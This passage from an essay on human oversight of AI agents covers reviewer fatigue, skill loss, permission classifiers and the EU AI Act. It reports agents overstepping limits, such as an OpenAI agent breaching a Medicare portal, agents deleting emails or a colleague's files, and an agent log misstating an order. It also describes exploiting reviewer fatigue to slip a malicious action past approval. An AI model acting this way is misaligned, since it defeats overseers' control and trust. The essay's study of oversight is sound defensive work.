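| Before OpenAI told the agency that runs the portal | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Before the prime minister's office heard | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

The longest delay was in noticing the breach. OpenAI found it only when it reviewed billions of past agent runs, after its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. It had documented the incident by 12 August, so it may have known slightly earlier.

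OpenAI then took about four weeks to tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating and give a detailed account, and it accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) quotes no one at the company blaming a queue. Like the staff at Knight Capital, OpenAI seems to have waited for a full diagnosis before taking a step that didn't require one. A short warning in August would have let the agency close the security hole while the investigation continued.

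The warning eventually went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. They saw it after almost 36 hours, began testing the claim on Monday 14 September, and confirmed the flaw the next day, having already started repairs. According to Bot Mutiny, the agency told Australia's signals intelligence agency on 15 September but did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, although OpenAI had offered a briefing in its email. The prime minister said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

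This incident shows that an organisation can add weeks to a repair even with only one problem to report, but we can't tell from one incident whether such delays are getting longer.

### Warnings inside agent systems

AI agents also fail to act on warnings. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original mistake typically came about a fifth of the way through the run, leaving plenty of time to correct it. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the mistake appeared in the record before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but none of the responses fixed it.

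The last result is less bad than it sounds, because the sample excluded successful runs and so would have missed many cases where a warning led to a successful repair. Claude also annotated the runs, and rated its confidence as high for only 38 of the 95. The study therefore shows that agents can have the evidence they need and ignore it, but it does not show how often warnings work.

It also doesn't cover alerts that reach people. Companies that monitor their agents could help settle that question by publishing how many alerts they raise each month, how many a person reads, and how many lead to a correction.

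### Can AI close the gap by making the repairs?

If AI drafts a patch for each flaw and cuts the time for a fix from three hours to an hour and a half, the team with 100 hours a week can check and fix all 40 reports. The backlog stops growing, although the 780 old problems remain. But if better AI also doubles the number of reports to 80, checking them takes 80 hours and the team completes only 13 fixes. Faster repair helps only if checking gets faster too, or if fewer bad reports arrive.

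Anthropic is counting on repairs to speed up. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces that from January 2027 maintainers will get 30 days to deal with serious flaws before the details become public, and 45 days for others, down from 90. It argues that models can now help write fixes, and that a flaw found by one model is increasingly likely to be found by another, so secrecy protects users for less time. Anthropic will include a patch or workaround with its reports where it can.

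That is a reasonable argument for moving faster, but a deadline doesn't give maintainers more hours to work on fixes. Some serious flaws that Anthropic reported under the old policy have already passed 90 days without publication, and it has given their maintainers another 30 days. It also allows more time for flaws that need it, and exempts AI findings that no person has reviewed.

Patches written by AI also need review, and most of the programmers whom Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed doubted that people could keep up. People can clear a review queue without doing the work, which is not true of a list of security flaws. If agents produce 40 changes a week and a team has time to read 25, the team can approve the other 15 unread. Its records will show no backlog, but after a year its software will contain 780 changes that nobody has checked.

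## Does delegating a task make it harder to take back?

A team that approves an agent's code without reading it may later have to repair that code without the agent, perhaps because the agent keeps failing to fix a bug it introduced. Someone then has to understand software that nobody on the team wrote or read. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described much the same problem in industrial plants.

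She argues that designers automate everything they can and leave the operator with whatever they couldn't work out how to automate, including unexpected problems. When operators have to take over, something has usually gone wrong already, so they need more skill than on an ordinary day. But the machine has been doing the routine work that would have kept them in practice.

Bainbridge gives the example of moving a process to a new setting. An experienced operator does this smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct back and forth. A former expert who has only been monitoring may overshoot too, and then can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. Diagnosing an unusual fault also takes practice, because people forget most of what they learn in a classroom but never use.

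The company installed the machine because it does the job better than a person, and often faster than a person can follow. An operator who only monitors it also can't check each decision, only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task".

The loss of skill may take years to show. Bainbridge reports a concern that the people monitoring automated plants were "riding on their skills" from having once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. She concludes that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most investment in training. Her paper is mainly an argument, with few measurements. She mentions one plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch to manual control. She takes this as a sign of how much people value their skills, though running the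 plant by hand must also have kept the operators in practice.

### Losing track of the work

Even a highly skilled operator can't take over well without knowing what has been happening. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the state of the plant. Someone who has to take over from a machine within seconds doesn't have time to do this.

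Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Gouraud and colleagues, following Endsley and Kiris (1995), define it as a person's failure to perceive what is happening, understand what it means, or foresee what will happen next. Endsley and Kiris had people do a navigation task with a program that helped make the decisions. When the program failed, people who were less aware of the situation took longer to decide what to do. How much awareness people lost depended largely on how much control they had kept.

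In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments on how the degree of automation affects people. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with negative values meaning that more automation went with worse results.

| What the experiments measured | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 |
| Performance after people took over from failed automation | −0.34 |
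| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |

Endsley and Kiris's experiment found a correlation of −0.84 for performance after taking over, but several others found practically no effect. The harm seemed most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information and began choosing actions, as AI agents do. These figures measure how consistently people did worse, but not by how much, so a reliable one-second delay could produce the same correlation as a reliable one-minute delay.

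Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that the pattern holds for professionals doing complex work. Only four of the 18 experiments included people who weren't students. They list a result for performance after taking over for only one of those four, which tested air traffic controllers and found no effect. In their own study of licensed nuclear plant operators in a full simulator, awareness improved with more automation. There is therefore reasonable evidence for the pattern in people with a few hours' training, but little evidence about experts.

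It is also unclear how far findings from planes and power plants apply to office work, a question Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) raise in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*. One important difference is whether the work can stop. Bainbridge points out that some processes are simple and cheap to shut down, while pilots have to keep the aircraft flying as they work out what is wrong. A programmer can usually pause an agent and spend 20 minutes reading what it did, losing little but the time, though this helps only if they can still understand what they read.

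### Losing a skill, or never gaining it

Loss of skill is hard to study because it takes months, and the people who use a machine most may differ from others to begin with. The best-known evidence involving AI is a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, in which doctors who had begun using AI in some colonoscopies found fewer precancerous growths than before in those they did without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) cites this study among evidence it describes as largely correlational. The study did not use random assignment, so other changes over the same period, such as a different mix of patients, could explain some or all of the fall.

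Randomised trials are better at showing cause and effect, but most last an hour or two, so they mainly test whether people learn less in the first place. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a trial by researchers affiliated with Anthropic, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code that was new to all of them. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant that could write complete solutions.

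Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored about four points lower, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% difference, and they had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Participants without AI had run into more errors while working and had to fix them alone, which was probably good practice.

Quiz scores seemed to depend a lot on how people used the assistant. The four who had it write the code averaged 39%, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the second group may have scored higher just because they were keener to learn.

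Liu and colleagues found a smaller effect in a skill people already had. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments, 585 people worked through 11 problems and then three more. About half of the people had AI for the first 11, and nobody had it for the last three. The AI group solved 71% of the last three problems, and the other group solved 77%. An earlier version found a much larger gap, with 57% for the AI group and 74% for the other, but its rules for excluding people probably removed more weak participants from the group without AI.

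Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget fractions, so the AI group had probably missed some practice or become less willing to make an effort. In the first experiment they skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% for the others, but in the second the difference was small enough to be due to chance. However, *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) cites a study of 69 learners aged 10 to 17 in which access to a code generator did not harm learning.

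### Taking back code that an AI wrote

Two newer trials more closely resemble the situation of someone taking over an agent's work. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 students built a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Some had an agent that edited their files directly. The rest had a chatbot that offered only short, generic pieces of code, so they had to write most of the program themselves.

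The agent users built more accurate games but did much worse on questions about their own code. All the students then had to add features without the agent. The agent users did about as well as the others or slightly better, because they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally accurate, the agent users did worse. That comparison is a little unfair to them, since chatbot users who reached the same accuracy had done more of the work themselves and may have been stronger programmers in ways that a background quiz didn't measure.

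Delegating clearly reduced understanding in this trial, but did not clearly make the work harder to take back. The result was much worse when people had to find a fault. In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, Sankaranarayanan (2026) had 78 novices spend up to 90 minutes building an app for choosing university courses. Sankaranarayanan then took away the AI, inserted a bug that made chosen courses disappear when the page reloaded, and gave participants 30 minutes to fix it.

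| How people built the app | Average score for the app | Repaired the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 65% | 18 of 26 (69%) |
| With AI | 92% | 6 of 26 (23%) |
| With AI, but explaining its code before using it | 89% | 16 of 26 (62%) |

The people who worked without AI had less complete apps, which may have made the bug easier to find. The two AI groups are a fairer comparison because they used the same model and their apps were about equally good. The group that had to explain the code repaired it far more successfully. But that group also spent longer building their apps (65 minutes, compared with 48), and the extra time may have helped as much as the explaining.

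### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues go beyond the findings of these trials and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their view, people who rely on agents get less practice at looking for evidence, considering alternatives and working through problems, and over time they lose the abilities they need to catch an agent's mistakes.

Mitchell and colleagues add that weaker oversight could also affect the agents, through what they call a "potential" feedback loop. Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how often users disapprove. A tired or less skilled overseer may approve a plan because its summary is confidently worded and easy to skim. If developers count that approval as a success, training will favour agents that write such summaries, and overseers will find it even easier to approve plans without checking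 them.

The evidence for each part of the argument varies a good deal:

| Claim | Evidence from AI agents and coding assistants | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Delegating reduces understanding | Trials with students and novices | Experiments on situation awareness |
| Poorer understanding makes it harder to take over | Large effect on repairs, unclear effect on adding features | Experiments mostly with students |
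| Existing skills fade over months | Self-reports | Industrial operators, colonoscopy |
| Less skilled overseers miss more faults | Beginners fixed fewer silent defects in a small experiment | Bainbridge's argument about diagnosis |
| Poor approvals train agents to be harder to oversee | None that measures the whole loop | Users often prefer chatbots that agree with them |

Some evidence suggests that users of coding assistants are missing practice at solving errors themselves. *Programming by Chat* (2026), the analysis of 11,579 real programming sessions, finds that developers often just report that something is "still not working" and leave the assistant to find out why. In the Trio trial, people probably learned most from solving errors alone.

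Researchers don't yet know whether this weakens experienced programmers over months or years. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that trials can measure learning but are too small to show what is happening across a profession, while usage logs cover huge numbers of people but don't record what they learn.

The feedback loop is plausible, but it depends on how developers train their models. Mitchell and colleagues see developers' move towards feedback from AI systems as another reason not to rely on people to correct the training. This shift would also weaken the loop, because careless human approvals would have less influence. The loop could still continue if the AI systems giving the feedback had learned from careless approvals.

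I also think the slogan is mistaken about which activity does harm. These trials mostly compare people who did the work with people who delegated it, so they show the effects of delegating. To show that overseeing does harm, researchers would have to compare people who delegate and check with people who delegate and don't. In the closest comparison, from the game-building trial, students who accepted the agent's changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions about their code, while those who let changes through automatically averaged 62%. The groups had only seven and six students, respectively, and the more careful students also knew more beforehand, but nothing here suggests that checking made anyone worse.

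### Which skills are worth keeping?

To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. A harder objection is that some skills may not be worth keeping. One student in the game-building trial asked, "What's the point of learning all this", given that the AI could build the game. If an agent writes better code than its user, the user will usually make things worse by taking over.

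The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* proposes asking "whether that human could still do the job without the AI". As a general rule, this seems too demanding. Keeping a skill in practice is worthwhile when:

chance of needing it in a year × loss it would prevent > yearly cost of keeping it

Suppose a programmer has to practise for an hour a week, or about 50 hours a year, to stay able to do a certain job by hand. If they need to do it by hand about once in ten years, the practice is worthwhile only if it saves at least 500 hours on that occasion. If all ten members of a team practise, it has to save 5,000 hours. The team would probably do better to have only one or two people keep the skill, provided they don't leave.

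This reasoning applies best to skills that people use only to produce the work. Shen and Tamkin expect that remembering the exact form of commands will matter less as AI writes more code, and they left code writing out of their quiz. The skills they consider important for overseeing AI are finding errors, reading code, and understanding the principles behind it. An overseer also has to know the subject, like the biologists who caught the agent's shortcut with the fruit fly data.

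People may not be able to learn these skills separately. In the Trio trial, the programmers who were best at finding errors had written the code themselves. Even the students who accepted the agent's changes file by file understood their games less well than the average student who used the chatbot. Programmers may therefore need to write a lot of code before they can judge an agent's, even if they write very little afterwards. No trial has tested how much they need to write.

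How much manual skill an overseer needs also depends on what happens when the automation fails. A pilot whose autopilot fails has to fly the plane, but a programmer whose agent breaks a website may only need to notice the problem and restore yesterday's version, which takes much less skill than rebuilding the site. If a defect has gone unnoticed for months, though, yesterday's version will contain it too, and somebody will have to find it in the code.

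## What helps people keep effective oversight?

Occasionally doing a task by hand keeps a person's skills in use and also seems to make them watch the machine more closely afterwards. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) gave people the same three tasks as in the 1993 flight simulator experiment, again with an automated routine checking the engine readings. For the first 40 minutes under automation, everyone caught few of the routine's failures.

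Taking over an automated task for ten minutes improved people's monitoring once the automation resumed. In an experiment with three half-hour sessions, one group took over the engine readings from the automation midway through the second session. In another group, only people who had been missing too many of the automation's failures did so. Both groups then caught significantly more failures during the remaining 40 minutes, though nobody knows how much longer the benefit would have lasted.

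Giving the task back only to people who are missing failures saves effort, but it requires knowing who they are. The researchers knew because they had planned the failures. An employer would have to plant failures or have everyone take turns doing the task by hand. No one seems to have tested either approach with users of AI agents.

### Getting people to look

People also check more after they have seen a machine fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated plant with a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced faults that set off no alarm, while the others were only told that this could happen. The first group later relied less on the alarms and made fewer errors of omission. But they trusted the system's diagnoses as much as before, and followed wrong ones about as often.

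People seem to learn to distrust the particular function they saw fail. In a similar experiment from the same year, trainees who had experienced rare failures of a diagnostic aid checked its advice more thoroughly, though not perfectly. Both experiments were small, but they suggest that training for users of an AI agent should show it making several kinds of mistake, such as deleting the wrong folder and reporting a false result. Warnings alone probably do little. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* goes further and concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias.

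Another approach is to monitor the overseer. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people who each drove a Tesla with its Autopilot system for a month. The car used small forces on the steering wheel as a sign that the driver was paying attention. If it sensed none, it flashed a light, then sounded tones, and finally slowed down and disabled Autopilot's steering for the rest of the trip.

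The drivers learned to respond faster, so fewer alerts escalated. They also spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things, which set off more first alerts. Some ignored the alerts for long enough to lose Autopilot, which happened 16 times in all. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, drivers also took their hands off the wheel sooner after each alert as the month went on. (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers.)

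The drivers had learned how long they could look away and how little they had to do to silence the alert. The study had no comparison group without reminders, so drivers might have looked away even more without them. Eye-tracking cameras would measure attention better than sensors that detect force on the wheel, but a person can look at a hazard without noticing it.

Leaving the person something to do may work better. Some cars let the driver make small steering adjustments without switching the automation off. In a survey described in IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, owners of these cars were 40–48% less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. The survey did not measure how they actually drove, and more careful drivers may have chosen those cars.

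### Helping people notice

Airport X-ray systems routinely add a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to about 1–4% of the images of passengers' bags, then tell the screener that the threat was fake. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes threats less rare, which should counter people's tendency to miss rare targets, and gives screeners feedback they almost never get from real threats.

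Buser (2023) found in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* that screeners' results on planted images can be a valid measure of how well they detect real threats, although a reasonably reliable score takes about 100 planted images per person. If 2% of bags have a planted image, each screener would need to inspect about 5,000 bags to see that many. Buser also cites a finding that a third of planted images look unrealistic, so some screeners may learn to spot fakes.

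Whether planting faults helps people find real ones is less certain. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports a benefit in laboratory searches. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that, in a simulation of breast screening, people found more targets when some were planted, but their false-alarm rate almost tripled, to about 20%. They had become more willing to say "yes" without getting better at telling targets from non-targets.

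Greater willingness to raise an alarm can still be useful, depending on the consequences of a false one. Suppose 5 of 1,000 cases are faulty, and planting faults raises the share that people catch from 60% to 80% while false alarms rise from 7% to 20%. People then catch one more fault and raise about 129 more false alarms. This isn't worthwhile if each false alarm calls a healthy woman back for tests. If each one takes a programmer 20 seconds of rereading, the extra alarms take 43 minutes in total, which is well worth it to save a database.

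Mitchell and colleagues, who propose planting errors in agents' output, also recommend enforced breaks. European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes at a time, but in Buser's laboratory test, screeners who took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes did no better than those who worked for a full hour. In a four-month study at an airport, screeners caught fewer threats later in a session, but only when they had many images to inspect per minute. Slowing the pace of work may therefore help more than adding breaks.

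Another proposal is to have people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This should work because people tend to agree with an answer they have already seen. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it, but they list remedies without testing them. They also cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

A radiologist can easily read a scan before seeing the software's opinion, but a programmer who worked out the code before seeing the agent's version would already have done the job. Programmers could instead write down one or two tests before looking at the agent's code, such as checking that a charge and an equal refund add up to zero. In the experiment with silent defects, the most common failure was not checking anything that mattered, so writing tests first might help, but the idea needs to be studied.

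### A clearer display, and more misplaced confidence

Better displays seem likely to help with long, confusing logs. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser, each with a new group of 12 people. In the first study, one person asked for a pizza and ended up with side dishes too. The agent recorded in its log that it had added three items to the order, and the person believed this, although the browser showed only two.

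For the last study, the researchers built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant screenshots. A green tick meant that the agent had met a requirement. Each person judged four finished tasks with the new display and four with the old one. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
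| Time taken to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The gain in accuracy was two more correct judgements out of 48, which could easily be chance, and the time saving could be chance too. The rise in misplaced confidence is slightly better supported, and the ticks may explain it. The researchers based the ticks on the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement that the agent wrongly thought it had met still got a tick. People could also do the tasks themselves in the browser, so the displays may have mattered less than they would in ordinary work.

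Restating an agent's account of what it did more clearly makes the account easier to believe, whether or not it is true. Showing independent evidence, such as the contents of the shopping basket beside the user's request, would probably help more.

### Making it easier to act

There is much less evidence on how to get people to act on what they notice. The case for the remedies below comes mostly from accidents in which these remedies were missing.

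A stop control has to work even if the agent ignores instructions, for example by ending its process or withdrawing its access. The Meta director whose agent was deleting her emails had no such control on her phone. Anthropic's Claude Code has one for sessions with no user present. If the classifier that checks actions keeps blocking them, it ends the session instead of waiting for a person to answer.

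Stopping the agent should also do little harm. In the earlier example, the overseer should step in when the chance of a fault is above 10%. If the agent can pause and resume without losing its work, a needless interruption might do a fifth as much harm. The threshold then falls to about 2%, so people can act on a faint suspicion.

A late response does less harm if the action can be reversed. Anthropic lets Claude edit files in the project folder without consulting the classifier, partly because version control, which stores earlier versions, lets users review the changes. Version control protects only the files that the user has saved in it, and only if somebody notices the damage. It makes sense to reserve approvals for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

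Each alert also needs a named person to answer it, and a second person in case the first doesn't. Knight Capital's warning emails went to a group, and OpenAI's warning about the Medicare breach went to a general inbox. Naming an owner takes little effort and would probably have helped in both cases, provided that the person understood the message and had authority to act. But since neither alert had a named owner, these cases aren't direct evidence that naming one works.

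The evidence for deadlines is mixed. The rush of tax filings just before the due date suggests that deadlines prompt some people to act, but students who set their own deadlines completed no more tasks than other students. A deadline for repairs may help a team that keeps putting them off, but it probably won't help one that receives more reports than it can handle.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that overseers shouldn't gain from approving the work, and that employers should drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. These measures address cases where overseers bear all of the loss from a delay but little of the loss from a fault. Most users of agents oversee work they asked for, so it would be hard to arrange for an overseer with no interest in approving it.

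### Asking people fewer questions

If reviewers get tired, asking them to approve more actions can reduce safety. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored this with a simulation. A filter scores each of an agent's actions for risk, lets the low-scoring ones through, and sends the rest to a person. The person catches every dangerous action until they reach their capacity. After that:

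chance of catching a dangerous action = 1 − 0.02 × number of reviews beyond capacity

The chance never falls below 20%. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, it is down to 80% after 35 reviews and reaches the minimum after 65.

Turan ran 125 actions, mostly difficult cases, through this model. When the reviewer's capacity was 25, the safest policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when the reviewer saw everything. When the capacity was 50, the safest policy sent 72% of the actions and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when the reviewer saw everything.

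The benefit depends on the filter. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, of which 10 are dangerous, and the reviewer has a capacity of 25:

| Actions sent to the reviewer | Dangerous ones among them | Dangerous ones caught |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 10 | 5.6 |
| 39 chosen by a good filter | 9 | 8.5 |
| 39 chosen at random | 3.9 | 3.7 |

In the model, removing safe actions from review helps because the reviewer reaches the dangerous ones sooner, while still alert. Removing actions at random makes things worse because some dangerous ones then go unreviewed, and even an exhausted reviewer would catch one in five of those. Asking for fewer reviews therefore helps only if somebody can tell which actions to leave out.

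An attacker could also exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, when the filter sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved about 40% of the time. When it sent only 26%, the reviewer stayed fully alert until there were about 100 harmless actions.

Turan says this is a model, not a finding about people. It assumes the fatigue curve, a perfect reviewer at the start, and no recovery during the run. Anthropic's testers mostly approved the dangerous command even when it came early in a session, so real reviewers may start far from perfect. If so, fatigue has less room to worsen their performance, and a better filter may matter more than a lighter load.

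The model is still a reason to combine many small approvals into fewer, larger ones. A user might approve a plan at the start and review a batch of finished changes at the end, instead of answering 50 prompts in between. Users reject plans far more often than single commands. But a plan takes longer to judge, and it may leave out the command that does the damage. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. No trial has yet shown that people catch more dangerous actions when they answer fewer, larger questions.

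### Replacing the human check

Anthropic's auto mode uses a classifier to make most approval decisions. A quick first check flags suspicious actions, and a slower second check reasons about the flagged ones. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions.

In Anthropic's trial with planted commands, the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 (89.0%), while the human testers refused 13.6%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and people refused only six that the classifier allowed. If the same people had also checked every command, the share stopped would have risen to 89.6%.

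This is strong evidence that the classifier does better than inattentive people at spotting clearly dangerous commands. Real mistakes can be harder to recognise. In an earlier test of 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the classifier missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The test included only cases where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so it left out mistakes that nobody noticed. The classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

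In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" some proposed changes may not have agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic said that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

Anthropic also looked at real use in May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Serious harm meant harm at least as bad as deleting records from a live database.

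Users chose whether to use auto mode rather than being assigned to it at random, so those who used it may have differed from the others in skill or in the work they did. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, and users who followed similar advice would have done their most dangerous work with manual approval. Another AI model graded the harm, and the data came only from accounts that had agreed to share it.

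The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose there are 10,000 sessions of each kind, and Anthropic's systems flag 100 of the manual ones and 300 of those in auto mode. At the reported rates, about six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, so auto mode would be slightly more harmful overall despite its lower percentage. Anthropic doesn't give the figures needed to rule this out. A better test would be to randomly assign new users to one mode or the other and count serious harm across all their sessions.

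*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found many more misses than Anthropic had.

Even so, the case for replacing routine approvals with a classifier is fairly strong, because most users seem to approve nearly everything and a classifier isn't subject to fatigue. The case is weakest for people who do read the prompts and for work where only the user knows what is allowed.

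### Who watches the classifier?

People may stop monitoring a classifier that usually works, as they do with other automated systems. Users may notice and complain when it blocks a safe action, but they are less likely to notice when it allows a dangerous one, because their work continues uninterrupted. A company that relied on complaints would therefore hear mostly about excessive blocking, and might make the classifier too lenient.

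Reading a random sample of the actions a classifier allowed won't reveal many of its misses when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the classifier misses 17% of those. Someone who reads 300 allowed actions has only about a 5% chance of finding a miss. Testing the classifier on 100 known dangerous actions would reveal about 17 misses, but only of the kinds the testers thought to include.

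Outside testers can help keep oversight effective. Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research attack the classifier for two weeks, and used the successful attacks to improve it. Apollo then tried a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were artificial, so these figures don't show how often the classifier fails in normal use.

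People would still oversee the system, but as auditors who have time to think and don't have to stop each action within seconds. They would need to repeat the tests whenever the agent or the classifier changed, and have the authority to withdraw a classifier that failed.

### Decisions that stay with people

Some actions are dangerous only because of something the user knows and hasn't said. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the automatic permission checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files but doesn't say whose. The agent tries to delete a colleague's files, and the checker approves the deletion.

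The checkers approved 54–93% of the actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have allowed. For 132 of these 143 actions, the rule they broke appeared nowhere in the request or in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent could change, such as only files in a certain area that belonged to the user. They had the checkers judge the same actions again:

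| Checker | Forbidden actions approved, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

A stronger checker model did not reliably help. For Claude Code, a stronger model appeared to reduce misses, but only because it refused to judge any of the actions that reached its second check, and the software treats a refusal as a block.

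Stating the limits in one sentence at the start also prevented the mistakes that the checkers had been failing to catch in these tasks. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the added sentence, none of the 384 runs included a forbidden action, and the share that Claude Code completed correctly rose from 25% to 94%.

The benchmark was deliberately ambiguous, and Yang and colleagues took the added sentences from its answer key, so every added sentence was complete and correct. Real users will forget some limits, not know about others, and leave out those that seem too obvious to mention, such as not deleting a colleague's files. An agent that asks when the limits are unclear could help, though Yang and colleagues did not test how often it would need to ask.

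The user, or an employer who sets standing limits for everyone, therefore decides what an agent may access and whether to remove safeguards. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's settings file can't turn off permission checks. If the file contains such a setting, the session starts in Manual mode, so someone who downloads a stranger's project doesn't also accept that stranger's choice about oversight. Anthropic also designed the classifier never to approve sending private code or passwords to an outside service. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

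Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes personally makes sense if the reviewer knows the system and such changes are rare enough to read properly. A company that sends one reviewer 100 of them a day would recreate the problem auto mode was meant to solve, with more at stake in each decision.

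## What does the law ask of overseers, and how can their oversight be tested?

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the National Law Review, these include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A programmer who uses an agent to build an ordinary website is probably outside these rules, and private users have no oversight duty under the Act.

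### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 is mainly about design. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, has to enable overseers to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
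- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so riskier or more autonomous systems need stronger measures. The provider can build the measures into the system or specify what the deployer (the organisation using the system) should do.

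Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. If each wrongly confirmed a fifth of false matches, both would wrongly confirm only 4%, provided that neither influenced the other. However, EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum.

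The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. They must do this even if they don't yet know what has gone wrong, which Knight Capital's staff seem to have waited to find out.

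Making overseers aware of automation bias is probably the least useful of these duties. The students who followed a flight simulator's false instructions already knew it could make mistakes, and the pilots who shut down a healthy engine already knew that one warning message wasn't enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. An employer who gives a reviewer 400 cases a day creates much of that context, but the duty to enable awareness falls on the provider.

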